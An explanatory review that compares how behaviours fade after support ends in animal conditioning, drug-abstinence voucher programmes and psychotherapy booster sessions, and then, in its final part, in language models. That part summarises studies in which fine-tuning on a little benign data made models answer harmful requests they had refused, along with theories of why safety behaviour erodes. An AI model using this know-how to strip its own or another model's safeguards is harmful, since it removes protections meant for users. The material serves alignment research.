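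A longer period of rewarded abstinence may not weaken the motivation to seek the drug. *Translational opportunities in animal and human models to study alcohol use disorder* describes experiments in which animals chose each day between a drug and tasty food. When the food was no longer available, animals sought methamphetamine more after 21 days of choosing food than after one day. Similarly, Kirby and colleagues did not detect a lasting benefit from a longer voucher programme.

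Relapse after a voucher programme does not by itself show that an old habit has resurged. Cocaine is still rewarding, and a patient may go back to it because, without the vouchers, it is the most rewarding thing available to her. Resurgence experiments are better evidence of a surviving habit because the animals return to a lever that no longer produces a reward.

### Occasional rewards and thinning

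Behaviour that was rewarded only some of the time usually lasts longer after rewards stop than behaviour that was rewarded every time. *Avian Emotions* describes this partial reinforcement extinction effect as ubiquitous and found in many species.

One explanation is that animals used to occasional rewards take longer to notice that the rewards have stopped. A single failure is a clear sign of change if every press has produced food, but if each press has had a 10% chance of producing food, a run of 20 failures still has a 12% probability (0.9^20). *Avian Emotions* adds that when trials follow each other closely, an animal still remembers the last result when it responds again. An animal rewarded only occasionally has often responded while remembering a recent failure, so a failure disrupts it less.

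How long a behaviour seems to last also depends on whether researchers count responses or missed rewards. Suppose one rat, rewarded for every press, gives up after 20 unrewarded presses, and another, rewarded for one press in ten, gives up after 100. The second rat makes five times as many presses but misses only about ten rewards, while the first misses 20. In all the data that Nevin (2012) reviewed, animals with richer reward histories missed more rewards before their responding fell by half.

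The effect suggests that clinics should make rewards less frequent before ending them. A clinic could pay for every clean sample at first, then for half of them, and later for one in ten at random. By the time payments stopped, patients would be used to giving clean samples without pay. Laboratory studies of resurgence support this idea. Animals returned less to an old behaviour when the reward for its replacement had gradually become rarer than when it had stayed at its highest rate until it ended.

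Thinning may benefit patients less than these animals, because patients usually know when a programme will end and an irregular schedule cannot hide it. Prize draws already reward abstinence irregularly, yet Benishek and colleagues found that their advantage had disappeared by six months. Thinning may also leave a patient with too little incentive while she still needs it. Nevin and Grace (2000), in *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect*, point out that the end of rewards is only one threat to a new behaviour. Frequent rewards protect better against distraction and competing temptations, so a therapist has to judge which threat matters more.

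### The behavioural-momentum equation

Nevin and Grace compare a rewarded behaviour to a moving object. The rate of responding corresponds to the object's speed, and resistance to disruption corresponds to its mass. More frequent rewards give the behaviour more mass, so the same disruption slows it less. Their equation for extinction is:

log₁₀(Bₓ ÷ B₀) = −x(c + dr) ÷ rᵃ

- B₀ is the rate of responding before extinction, and Bₓ is the rate after a time x without rewards, measured here in sessions.
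- r is the number of rewards per hour during training.
- c is the disruption caused by breaking the link between response and reward.
- d sets how much the disappearance of the rewards changes the situation. The change, dr, is larger when rewards were frequent.
- a sets how strongly frequent rewards add to the behaviour's mass.

Nevin and Grace set c at 1 and estimated a = 0.35 and d = 0.001 from an experiment in which pigeons pecked keys for food. For a lean history of 15 rewards an hour, rᵃ is 2.58, and (1 + 0.015) ÷ 2.58 = 0.393. After one session without rewards, the birds should peck at 10^−0.393, or 40%, of their original rate. For a rich history of 60 rewards an hour, rᵃ is 4.19, and they should peck at 10^−0.253, or 56%, of that rate. The table extends the calculation to later sessions and higher rates.

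| Rewards per hour in training | After one session | After two sessions | After three sessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 40% | 16% | 7% |
| 60 | 56% | 31% | 17% |
| 500 | 68% | 46% | 31% |
| 4,000 | 53% | 28% | 15% |

A pigeon gets close to 4,000 rewards an hour when every peck brings food. This history gives the behaviour the most mass, but it also makes the start of extinction a much bigger change. With these values, persistence increases up to about 500 rewards an hour and then falls. The equation can therefore account for both the partial reinforcement effect and the greater persistence of richly rewarded behaviour at ordinary reward rates.

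Rewards can add mass to a behaviour even when they are not given for it. In the same experiment, pigeons that earned 15 rewards an hour on one key and 45 on another kept pecking the first key about as persistently as when they had earned all 60 on that key. Free rewards have a similar effect. Tota-Faucette taught children to relax their muscles. After all rewards stopped, the children stayed relaxed for longer in a setting where they had also received extra points or toys for free.

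Extra rewards can also make an unwanted behaviour more persistent. Mace worked with a child with a learning disability who stole food. Rewarding proper eating reduced the thefts, but when staff then physically blocked the thefts, the child kept trying for much longer than in an earlier period without those rewards. In *Behavioral momentum and relapse of extinguished operant responding*, Podlesnik and Shahan (2009) added free rewards to one of two training situations. After extinction, the old response returned more strongly in that situation, whether they tested renewal, reinstatement or resurgence. Vouchers might also strengthen a drug habit if patients received them where they used drugs, but clinics normally hand them out somewhere else.

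The equation fits some data badly, and the pigeon experiment was an easy test of it. Nevin and Grace estimated four parameters (two of them for other kinds of disruption) from nine measurements at only two reward rates. The model explained 91% of the variation, but they accept that this is weak support. The lower two rows of the table extrapolate far beyond those rates. The equation also allows responding only to fall as x increases, so it cannot produce the rise often seen at the very start of extinction, or spontaneous recovery.

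In *To augment yet not contradict*, Case (2000) combined 45 early studies that varied the size of rewards and concluded that the results contradicted the model. Nevin later found that the relation between reward rate and persistence is different when animals experience only one rate than when they alternate between two. In *Contrasting effects of reinforcer rate and magnitude on differential resistance to change*, Costa, da Silva and colleagues (2025) had people do a computer task for money or snacks, then made the required response more physically demanding. Larger rewards did not make the behaviour more persistent in two experiments. The equation is more useful for comparing two reward histories in the same animal than for predicting how long a patient will stay abstinent.

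### Relearning what seems lost

A behaviour that has disappeared can still make relearning faster. In his memory experiments, Ebbinghaus measured this advantage, called savings, by learning lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them later. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* gives the formula:

savings = (L − Lₜ) ÷ L

L is the time or number of repetitions needed to learn the list initially, and Lₜ is the time or number needed to relearn it after a delay t. If a student needs 20 repetitions initially and 12 a month later, savings are (20 − 12) ÷ 20, or 40%. This is true even if she could recall none of the syllables before relearning, in which case a recall test would have given a persistence rate of zero.

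Some of that gain may come from practice at learning lists. A researcher could check this by giving the student a new list of equal difficulty on the same day. If she needs 16 repetitions to learn the new list and 12 to relearn the old one, remembering the old list has saved her only 4 of 16 repetitions, or 25%. Ebbinghaus tested only himself, and *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* notes that a study of one person cannot show whether other people forget in the same way.

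In conditioning, savings appear as rapid reacquisition. Napier and colleagues taught rabbits to blink at a signal, extinguished the response and then trained them again. These rabbits relearned the response faster than rabbits that had never been exposed to the signal learned it. The design ruled out spontaneous recovery and reinstatement as explanations.

After many extinction trials, rats can take longer to relearn a fear than they took to learn it, which makes savings negative. Bouton and Swartzentruber found slow relearning even where other evidence showed that the original memory had survived. Low savings therefore do not prove that the memory is gone, though high savings are good evidence that some of it remains.

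Bouton explains this by treating recent experience as part of the context. A smoker has usually smoked many cigarettes in close succession, so one cigarette can bring back the habit and turn a lapse into a relapse. His team weakened this effect in the laboratory by continuing to give animals food on one in eight trials during extinction. Their responses declined less completely than in ordinary extinction, but returned more slowly when regular feeding resumed. Researchers can also look for savings in a language model by counting the training examples it needs to relearn a behaviour.

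## Booster sessions after psychotherapy

In the laboratory, a reminder of extinction can help keep an old fear from coming back. Psychotherapists try something similar with booster sessions, which briefly restore a patient's support after treatment ends and are meant to maintain its gains. If those gains fade partly because patients forget or stop using what therapy taught them, an hour or two of help might preserve months of progress.

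### What a booster contains

A booster session mostly repeats material from the main treatment. The therapist asks how the patient has been coping, reviews the skills she learned and helps her plan for difficulties. Boosters often take place within a few months of the last regular session. For example, *The (cost-)effectiveness of early intervention (MBT-early) versus standard protocolized treatment (CBT)*, the plan for a Dutch trial with adolescents, describes 12 to 16 sessions of CBT, after which therapists may offer boosters for three months.

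In *Effectiveness of a blended booster programme for the long-term outcome*, de Gier, Beckerman and colleagues (2023) studied a more elaborate booster in the Netherlands, for people with multiple sclerosis (MS) who had completed 20 weeks of CBT for severe fatigue. Two and four months later, patients in the booster group had a video consultation with the same therapist. They could also use five online modules on topics such as sleep, activity and how to think about ordinary tiredness.

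Hadjistavropoulos, Peynenburg and colleagues (2022), in *A randomized factorial trial of internet-delivered cognitive behavioural therapy*, tested a much smaller booster in Canada. Patients took an eight-week online course for depression and anxiety, with weekly messages from a therapist. In week 16, some could open one extra lesson, which reviewed skills such as challenging negative thoughts and gradually facing fears. This group could also write to their therapist for two more weeks.

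The same trial offered some patients four more weeks of support as soon as the course ended. More than half of those who accepted wanted time to finish the lessons, so they were still in treatment. A booster differs from this kind of extension because the patient has had to manage alone for a while and can discuss with her therapist what went wrong. Continuing the therapy only postpones the end of support, much as giving vouchers for 36 weeks instead of 12 does.

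Booster sessions can be closer to a second course of therapy than to a reminder of the first. In a Swedish trial for depression, reported in *Evaluating the necessity of booster sessions in relapse prevention for depression* (Hlynsson, Kristjánsson and colleagues, 2025), the boosters were eight sessions over eight consecutive weeks. Participants had already had an online treatment based on either exercise or behavioural activation, which encourages people to do more things they find rewarding. The boosters included relaxation, mindfulness and challenging negative thoughts, some of which was probably new to them.

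### Why a booster might help

Practice after a delay may teach a patient something that practice during therapy cannot. Bouton's experiments suggest that as time passes and surroundings change, people find it harder to recall what they learned in therapy. A patient who has to recall a breathing exercise at home two months later is practising under the conditions in which she will need it. She may also need little help, because people often relearn things faster than they first learned them, an effect called savings. This is consistent with an older meta-analysis, summarised by Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues, in which boosters seemed to work as well as repeating the whole treatment when patients' symptoms began to return.

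A booster also gives the therapist a chance to notice a setback early. A patient recovering from depression may have stopped seeing friends without thinking much of it, and her therapist can point this out before she becomes ill again. The Dutch team chose their module topics with this in mind. In an earlier trial, patients whose fatigue came back had become sleepier during the day, found it harder to stay active and reported more trouble thinking. But a booster on a fixed date can only catch a setback that has already begun, so a consultation four months after therapy will do little to detect one that starts in the ninth month.

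A booster appointment may prompt patients to start using the skills they learned in therapy again. A patient who knows that her therapist will ask about her exercises has a reason to do them that week. If boosters work this way, they are a form of continued support, and their effect should fade after the last one. A booster that helps a patient relearn a skill could have a longer-lasting effect. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers need to keep measuring outcomes long after the final booster.

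### Comparing programmes with and without boosters

The best-known evidence in favour of boosters for young people is a meta-analysis by Gearing and colleagues (2013), *The effectiveness of booster sessions in CBT treatment*. It covers 53 studies of CBT for mood or anxiety disorders, with 1,937 children and adolescents. It favours boosters even after adjustment for differences between studies in the number of sessions and in patients' age, sex and diagnosis.

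The weakness is that the analysis compares studies that used boosters with studies that did not. It also measures patients' improvement from before treatment, which includes any recovery they would have made without therapy. Lee, Gearing and Schwalbe (2012) note in an earlier conference paper, *Do Booster Sessions Boost the Efficacy of Child and Adolescent CBT Treatment*, that most studies of CBT for young people do not use boosters. Those that do are therefore unusual, and they may also have had better-trained therapists or more money. One way to check for this is to compare patients' improvement at the end of the main treatment, because boosters cannot explain a lead that existed before any patient had received one.

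*Primary Prevention of Cannabis Use* (Norberg, Kezelman and Lim-Howe, 2013), a review of 25 randomised trials with teenagers and young adults, shows how misleading such comparisons can be. Of the programmes with boosters, 89% had at least one statistically significant result, compared with 44% of those without. The first three rows of the table come from the review, and the others are calculated from its data.

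| | Programmes with boosters | Programmes without boosters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of trials | 9 | 16 |
| Trials with at least one significant result | 8 (89%) | 7 (44%) |
| Median size of the significant effects | 0.15 SD | 0.22 SD |
| Median number of participants | 1,664 | 748 |
| Average number of results per trial | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Share of all results that were significant | 51% | 33% |

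The trials with boosters were typically more than twice as large, and a large trial can detect a smaller effect. For two equal groups with N participants in total, the smallest effect that reaches significance is roughly:

smallest significant effect (SD) ≈ 3.92 ÷ √N

The threshold for success is 0.10 SD in the typical trial with boosters, which has 1,664 participants, and 0.14 SD in the typical trial without them, which has 748. A programme with an effect of 0.12 SD would therefore count as a success only in the trial with boosters. The thresholds are higher when researchers randomly assign whole schools instead of individuals, but a larger trial still has a lower threshold than a smaller one.

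The trials with boosters also had more chances to succeed, because each reported more results. If a programme has no effect, the chance that at least one of five independent results will look significant is 23%, compared with 10% for two results. One programme, Keepin' it R.E.A.L., accounted for 18 of the 49 results in the booster group. Four of the 18 were significant, and the largest effect was 0.12 SD, but the programme counts as one of the eight successes.

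Two of the nine trials could have provided a much better test, because they included the same programme with and without boosters. But their analyses combined the two versions, so the review could not isolate the effect of the boosters. Norberg and colleagues themselves warn that most of the significant effects were small or trivial.

### The claim that boosters cut relapse by a fifth

Hlynsson and colleagues write that boosters reduce the risk of relapse in adults with depression by over 20% for up to 24 months, compared with usual care. If half of patients would otherwise relapse, a 20% reduction would lower that share to 40%, so a few short sessions would prevent a relapse in one patient in ten.

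However, the two meta-analyses they cite cover more than boosters. Clarke and colleagues (2015) reviewed non-drug treatments for adults who had recovered from depression, and Krijnen-de Bruin and colleagues (2022) reviewed psychological treatments to prevent relapse in anxiety and depression. A patient who recovered with medication and then has a full course of psychotherapy fits that description but has no earlier therapy to boost. The same problem affects an internet trial that Hlynsson and colleagues cite in support of boosters. Its participants had partly recovered from depression but had never had internet-based CBT. The trial suggests that therapy can prevent relapse, but it isn't evidence that a short reminder of earlier therapy can.

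The comparison with usual care is also hard to interpret. NIHR's *Talking therapies may prevent relapse of depression*, a summary by Britain's public funder of health research, notes that Clarke and colleagues had trouble establishing how much medication patients in the trials were taking. Their review did not directly compare psychotherapy with continued medication. A large trial that made this comparison found the two treatments equally effective. The benefit of extra psychological treatment may therefore be smaller for patients who stay on antidepressants.

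Additional contact with a health service also seems unlikely to prevent relapse by itself. The Mental Elf, a website that discusses mental health research, notes that Clarke and colleagues found no effect for service-level interventions. The 20% figure is best read as an estimate for relapse-prevention treatments in general, many of which are much more substantial than a booster.

### Trials of boosters themselves

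The most encouraging randomised trial tested booster sessions for obsessive-compulsive disorder. As Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues describe it, patients who had completed an online course of CBT received three therapist-supported booster sessions six months later. They had fewer relapses and functioned better than patients without boosters at 7, 12 and 24 months after treatment. The benefit lasted long enough that the boosters probably did more than prompt patients to practise for a week or two.

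The older meta-analysis, which covered face-to-face therapy, found that boosters helped maintain gains in 58% of studies. These included studies of depression, smoking and weight loss. Chance alone would produce far fewer successes, but studies with positive results are more likely to be published. The count also doesn't measure how large the benefit was.

The three more recent trials introduced earlier found no clear benefit.

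| Trial | Patients | Outcome | With booster | Without booster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| de Gier and colleagues | 126 | Average fatigue one year after therapy began (8 to 56) | 32.3 | 32.6 |
| Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues | 434 | Average depression score at 26 weeks (0 to 27) | 6.04 | 6.25 |
| Hlynsson and colleagues | 262 | Interviews over 24 months that found depression | 5.7% | 6.3% |

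In the MS trial, 62 patients received boosters and 64 did not. The booster group scored 1.42 points lower on average across the two follow-ups, after adjusting for fatigue at the end of therapy (95% confidence interval from 3.81 points lower to 0.98 higher). At one year the difference was 2.01 points (interval from 4.76 lower to 0.75 higher). These results rule out the 6.7-point benefit the researchers had hoped for, but are compatible with a modest one.

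The Canadian trial randomly assigned patients to the standard course, the course with the option of four more weeks of support, the course with a booster, or the course with both. Just before the booster, depression scores on a 27-point scale averaged 6.30 among patients assigned a booster and 6.31 among the others. Ten weeks later they had fallen by 0.26 and 0.06 points, a trivial difference. The option of extra support made no clear difference to depression or anxiety either. About a third of patients did not complete the final questionnaires, so the researchers estimated their scores statistically.

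The Swedish trial followed 119 people who were offered the eight sessions and 143 who were not. Interviewers who did not know which group a participant was in checked for depression every three months. They found it 34 times in the booster group and 42 times in the control group. Only 55% of each group took part in the last interview, at 24 months, and over 95% of those interviewed in each group were not depressed. Hlynsson and colleagues report that these participants remained in remission, but some could have relapsed and recovered before then.

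This trial is weak evidence against boosters. It had only about half of the planned 500 participants. If boosters cut the rate of depression by 20%, the share of interviews that found depression would have fallen from 6.3% to 5.0%, and the observed 5.7% is about halfway between the two. However, the control group did significantly better in an analysis of the monthly questionnaires. Hlynsson and colleagues doubt that this difference matters clinically, but it gives no reason to suspect that the interviews missed a benefit. They also cite a trial by Peynenburg and colleagues in which a booster lesson did not improve students' outcomes.

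### Why the results are mixed

Booster sessions can prevent little fadeout when the gains from therapy mostly last without them. In the earlier trial of CBT for MS fatigue, therapy had lowered fatigue by 6.7 points, but the whole benefit had disappeared by the later follow-up. De Gier and colleagues designed their booster to prevent a loss of that size. In their own trial, however, fatigue in the group without boosters rose by only 1.7 points, from 30.9 to 32.6, so even a booster that prevented the entire rise would have made only that much difference. With about 62 patients in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.5 points but could easily miss one of 1.7.

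It is unclear why the gains lasted this time. The new treatment spread the same 12 sessions over 20 weeks instead of 16, which may have given patients more time to form new habits, but several shorter treatments in other trials also had lasting results. The control group may also have received part of the booster, because therapists knew by the last session which patients would not be coming back and may have spent more of that session preparing those patients for setbacks. The Canadian course likewise ended with a lesson on preventing relapse, so every patient who finished it had already made a plan.

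Average depression scores also continued to improve without boosters in the Canadian and Swedish trials, so across the three trials there was little worsening for a booster to reverse. None of the three kept an untreated group throughout follow-up, so stable scores do not prove that the original therapy's effect persisted in full.

A booster may also miss the patients who need it most. In the Canadian trial, only about half of the patients offered the booster opened it. They had been less depressed before therapy than those who ignored it and had put more effort into the lessons. At the end of the course, 21% of those who opened it still had clinically significant symptoms, compared with 34% of the others. The pattern was reversed for the extension, where 37% of the patients who asked for it still had clinically significant symptoms, compared with 20% of those who declined. Struggling patients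 seem to have wanted more therapy straight away, while those doing well came back for a refresher.

Low uptake also makes a real benefit harder to detect. The Canadian trial was large enough to detect an average difference of 0.25 SD between everyone offered the booster and everyone else. If only half of the patients offered a booster use it, it has to help those users by an average of 0.50 SD to produce that difference, which is a lot to expect from one online lesson.

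Patients who opened the booster became less disabled over the following ten weeks, while those who did not became slightly more disabled. The difference was significant by the trial's lenient standard, but it may not be due to the booster, because patients who were healthier and more diligent from the start might have done better anyway. Low uptake cannot explain the result of the MS trial, because 58 of its 62 booster patients attended at least one consultation and 50 attended both.

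Another possible explanation is that boosters are too small. In the Canadian trial, therapists spent an average of 130 minutes on each patient assigned to a booster and 117 minutes on each of the others, and the extra 13 minutes may not be enough. But booster size does not explain the pattern across trials, because three sessions helped patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder and eight had no clear benefit for people with depression. Hlynsson and colleagues suspect that some of the people who most needed their sessions did not complete them.

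Patients whose therapy worked but whose symptoms have begun to return probably stand to gain the most from a booster. According to earlier research that Hadjistavropoulos and colleagues cite, boosters do not seem to help when the original treatment failed, and patients who are still well have little to regain. A trial that offers everyone a booster on the same date may include few patients who improved and then started to worsen. Researchers could instead monitor patients after therapy and randomly assign them to a booster or no booster when their symptoms begin to return.

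In their protocol, *Testing non-inferiority of blended versus face-to-face cognitive behavioural therapy for severe fatigue*, the MS team proposed a simpler test of whether boosters worked differently for patients who were still severely fatigued after therapy than for those who were not. The 2023 article on the trial does not report the result.

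## How unrelated later training weakens a behaviour in a language model

Even a little unrelated training can severely weaken a behaviour in a language model. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 100 everyday instructions and answers, none of which contained anything harmful or showed a refusal. Afterwards the models gave unsafe answers to most of the harmful requests they had previously refused.

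### One set of weights for every task

A language model uses the same weights to produce recipes, proofs and refusals, so an update that improves one kind of answer can change the others. Suppose a toy network has two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its score for refusing a harmful request is 2w₁ − w₂, and its score for the right answer to a cookery question is w₁ + 3w₂. Training only on the cookery question increases each weight in proportion to its effect on the cookery score, say by 0.1 for w₁ and 0.3 for w₂. This raises the cookery score by 1.0 (0.1 + 3 × 0.3) and lowers the refusal score by 0.1 (2 × 0.1 − 0.3).

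Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, breaks the influence of one example on another answer into three factors:

- The similarity of the two, which measures how far they depend on the same weights in the same way. In the toy network it is 2 × 1 − 1 × 3 = −1. Researchers call the full table of these similarities a kernel.
- The prediction gap, the difference between what the model predicted for the training example and what the example contains.
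- A normalisation, needed because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so that raising one lowers others.

If the model already predicts a training example well, the gap between its prediction and the example is small, and training on it does little damage to other behaviours. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) similarly links drift away from alignment mainly to examples that differ greatly from the aligned model's predictions.

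Choosing training examples that least resemble harmful ones may reduce the loss of safe behaviour, but it didn't come close to preventing it in a study by Guo and colleagues. They ranked everyday examples by how closely the resulting updates resembled those from harmful examples, and trained a Llama model on the 100 least similar. The model then gave unsafe answers to 54% of harmful requests, compared with 83% after training on 100 random examples. A second ranking method was less reliable, and for one version of the model the examples it selected did more damage than random ones (71% against 63%).

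Researchers call the general problem catastrophic forgetting. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each round of post-training as a risk to what earlier rounds established. It also cites Zheng and colleagues, who found that some of the measured forgetting is "spurious", because the model still has the knowledge but has stopped applying it to the task.

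### The pull of pretraining

Shared weights explain why a behaviour changes, but not why it usually gets weaker. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further fine-tuning moves a model back towards the behaviour it learned in pretraining, because pretraining used so much more data. They call this tendency elasticity.

They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. A good predictor can give likely tokens short codes. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. Training therefore amounts to finding the shortest total code for the training data. Suppose a model of limited size has to compress a huge pretraining collection and a small alignment set, and someone adds a little new data. To fit the new data, the model must lose some accuracy on the old. Because the pretraining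 collection is so large, even a small loss of accuracy on it makes the total code much longer, so the total stays shortest if the model loses accuracy on the alignment set instead.

Ji and colleagues derive a rule from this:

size of dataset × loss of fit to that dataset = about the same for both datasets

The paper compares the pretraining and alignment datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a soft spring more than a stiff one. For a model with Olmo's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and 10 million tokens of alignment training, the fit to the alignment data would worsen roughly 590,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate because the theorem leaves a constant factor open.

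The theorem's weakness is that it describes a model trained on all the data together, whereas developers train on the datasets one after another, with no pretraining text present during the later fine-tuning. Pretraining can affect a later update only through the weights it produced, and the theorem does not show how those weights would preserve the relative sizes of the datasets. Ji and colleagues name a different limitation, their assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts.

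In their first test, the researchers fine-tuned models and saved copies at three points. They then trained later copies on earlier copies' responses, and earlier copies on later copies' responses, and compared the training loss, a measure of prediction error. The loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons, although in some the difference was tiny. For one Llama model, it was 0.159 going back and 0.202 going forward. This supports elasticity, but the later copies' responses may simply have been harder for any model to predict.

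Their other tests used later training that opposed the alignment, so they did not measure fadeout. Models trained on more alignment data started out better but deteriorated faster, and the initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. If the same pattern holds for unrelated training, fadeout will be a bigger problem for large commercial models than for the small ones that researchers usually study. Hou and colleagues cite one study that supports this, in which larger models forgot more knowledge and reasoning than smaller ones, across sizes from one to seven billion weights.

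### The rebound and driving forces

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) start from the individual training step instead of the size of the datasets. Their alignment score, S, is the probability that a model's response meets some criterion, such as being safe, averaged over prompts. They estimate S by having another model classify a sample of responses. If it classifies 900 out of 1,000 as safe, the estimated score is 0.9.

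They then work out how one small step of SFT changes the score. Their simplest case treats each response as a single token and assumes that training on one token does not directly change the scores of others:

change in S = η × S × (1 − S) × (driving force + rebound force)

rebound force = −S × C₊ + (1 − S) × C₋

- η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- C₊ is the concentration of the aligned responses. To calculate it, take each aligned response's share of all aligned responses, square the shares and add them up. A model with a single refusal has a concentration of 1, and a model with ten equally likely refusals has a concentration of 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.
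- C₋ is the same quantity for the non-aligned responses.
- The driving force is the overlap between the training data and the model's aligned responses, minus the overlap with its non-aligned responses.

The rebound force comes from how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the scores of responses. Each step raises the score of the response in the training example and lowers the score of every response in proportion to its current probability. Training on an unrelated example therefore causes the largest drop in the score of whichever response the model currently favours.

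Suppose 90% of a model's responses are aligned, the aligned and non-aligned responses share no tokens, and the non-aligned responses have a concentration of 0.1. The table compares a model that always refuses in the same words with one that has ten equally likely refusals. The "unrelated" examples overlap with neither kind of response, so their driving force is zero.

| | One fixed refusal | Ten equally likely refusals |
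| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of each refusal | 90% | 9% |
| Concentration of aligned responses | 1 | 0.1 |
| Rebound force | −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89 | −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08 |
| Driving force while alignment training continues | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total while alignment training continues | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Total during unrelated training | −0.89 | −0.08 |

The change in the score is each total multiplied by S × (1 − S), which is 0.09 in both columns, and by the learning rate. The model with one refusal loses alignment about 11 times as fast as the model with ten.

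The last two rows describe withdrawn support in the equation's terms. The rebound force acts throughout alignment training, but the driving force is stronger. When the alignment examples stop and other training continues, only the rebound force remains.

This rebound differs from elasticity because the simplified equation has no term for pretraining. If the concentrations stay fixed, the rebound pushes the score towards the point where the two halves of the rebound term cancel, S = C₋ ÷ (C₊ + C₋). That point is 9% for the model with one refusal and 50% for the model with ten, whatever the score was before alignment. A real model's concentrations change as it trains, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that a model can lose alignment without any pull towards its pretrained behaviour.

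The full equation covers responses of many tokens and uses the kernel to calculate how much training on one prompt affects the response to another. If a later example had no similarity to harmful requests, both forces would be zero and refusals would not change.

### Narrow and varied refusals

Huang and colleagues tested the role of concentration by teaching two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, to refuse harmful requests using four sets of responses. The narrowest set repeated the same apology every time, and the next contained ten stock refusals. The third contained safe responses written by another model, and the fourth, the most varied, contained those responses rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic and technical.

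The researchers then trained the models further on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers unrelated to safety. The models' safety rates fell, and they fell faster in models aligned on narrower data. Those models also started with lower safety rates, so the researchers compared how quickly the rates fell from the same level. Safety rates still fell faster with narrower data when the later training instead opposed the refusals.

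This is the most relevant test of the theory for withdrawn support, and the result matched the prediction. However, the models had already been trained on Alpaca. The researchers started with models that had no instruction training and used Alpaca to teach them to follow instructions before teaching them to refuse. Returning to Alpaca in the later phase may therefore have revived the habit of answering every request. The researchers also trained and tested refusals on the same harmful prompts, so the results reflect memory for practised cases more than a general disposition to refuse.

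The four sets differ in more than concentration. A stock apology is short and ignores the question, while a written response may explain what is wrong with the request and offer something else. Either difference could affect how long the behaviour lasts. The simplified equation also cannot explain the low initial safety rates of the models with narrow data. Huang and colleagues attribute these rates to a stronger rebound, but in the table above a fixed refusal also strengthens the driving force, and the total is larger than for ten refusals, so the model should learn the fixed refusal faster. Perhaps the full equation can explain the lower rates.

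In other experiments, the researchers varied the number of alignment steps before training the models in the opposite direction. The models quickly returned to their original behaviour however long the alignment training had lasted. The same happened when the researchers first taught a model to misbehave and then trained it on good examples. They did not report this comparison for unrelated training, so extra alignment steps might still help a behaviour last through that kind of training.

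### What is left after the behaviour has gone

The one lasting effect of longer alignment training was faster relearning. Huang and colleagues call this rehearsal priming, and it is the model's version of savings. They trained models towards a behaviour, trained them away from it until the score was back at its starting level, and then repeated the original training. The more steps the first phase had, the faster the behaviour returned. This held for safe responses, harmful advice, and positive or negative film reviews.

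Their explanation is that the score measures how many responses are aligned, but not which ones. Later training can return the number of safe responses to its starting level while the remaining safe responses still resemble those in the alignment data. The driving force depends on that resemblance, so it is stronger the second time.

They looked for this remnant by measuring how well Gemma-2-2B predicted the original safe responses once its safety score had returned to the baseline. In one run, the typical probability per token was 25% before alignment. After alignment training and a full reversal, it was 32% with 128 steps of alignment training and 35% with 1,024. The other two runs gave similar figures. A behavioural test would have shown no trace of the earlier training in any of these reversed models.

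Part of the increase could come from the reversal, which used unsafe responses to the same prompts and may have made the model more familiar with the subject matter. Testing a copy of the model that went through only the reversal would show how much of the increase this explains. Memory experiments use a new list of syllables for the same purpose.

The relearning experiments all used opposing data in the middle phase. Evidence after unrelated training comes from Guo and colleagues, who found that 10 safety examples were enough to eliminate unsafe answers after training on 100 everyday examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. These results don't show whether the earlier safety training reduced the number of examples needed, because nobody measured how many a model would have needed the first time. A model without any safety training might also learn a simple refusal from very few examples.

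Guo and colleagues also examined a model's internal processing for signs that it still had the behaviour. A language model processes text in successive layers, and researchers can estimate at each layer whether it is tending towards refusal or compliance. After unrelated training, the signal for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for compliance now grew earlier and ended up stronger. This resembles Bouton's account of extinction, in which later learning competes with the original learning without erasing it.

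Two of their other results add less than they seem to. When the researchers copied the final layer's activity from the aligned model into the weakened one, they recovered 97% of the preference for refusing. But hardly any processing remains after the final layer, so this is almost the same as copying the answer. They also made the weakened models begin each response with "I'm sorry", which reduced unsafe answers from 86% to 35% in one Llama model and from 60% to 2% in another. But a model that had never had safety training might also continue an apology with a refusal, because people often do.

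### How far the theory has been tested

Huang and colleagues never measured the two forces directly, because the quantities in the full equation are too large to compute for a real language model. They checked only whether safety rates rose and fell in the order the theory implies, and other explanations could account for the same order. The experiments covered only supervised fine-tuning, on models with two to eight billion weights.

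The theory also assumes that the kernel stays fairly stable during fine-tuning. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) provides some support for this. In its experiments the kernel changed in size, but its pattern of similarities hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 between the old and new patterns, where 1 means identical. The assumption is safest for short fine-tuning with small steps, and Huang and colleagues do not know whether it holds for commercial-scale training.

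### Predictions from the human evidence

The human and animal studies lead to five predictions about how unrelated later training affects a behaviour produced by a short alignment fine-tuning. In the table, an "untreated copy" is the same model with the same later training but no alignment fine-tuning.

| Finding in people or animals | Prediction for the model | Result that would contradict it |
| --- | --- | --- |
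| Educational effects shrank from 0.30 to 0.21 SD within a year on average | The behaviour weakens but remains more common than in an untreated copy | No loss, or no remaining difference |
| Larger educational effects lost more than smaller ones | Alignment training with a larger initial effect loses more percentage points | Equal losses from large and small effects |
| The drop after vouchers was smaller when patients also had CBT | The loss depends on the content of the later training | Equal losses after mathematics, code and conversation |
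| Rabbits relearned an extinguished response faster than new rabbits learned it | The model relearns the behaviour from fewer examples than an untreated copy needs | No difference in the number of examples |
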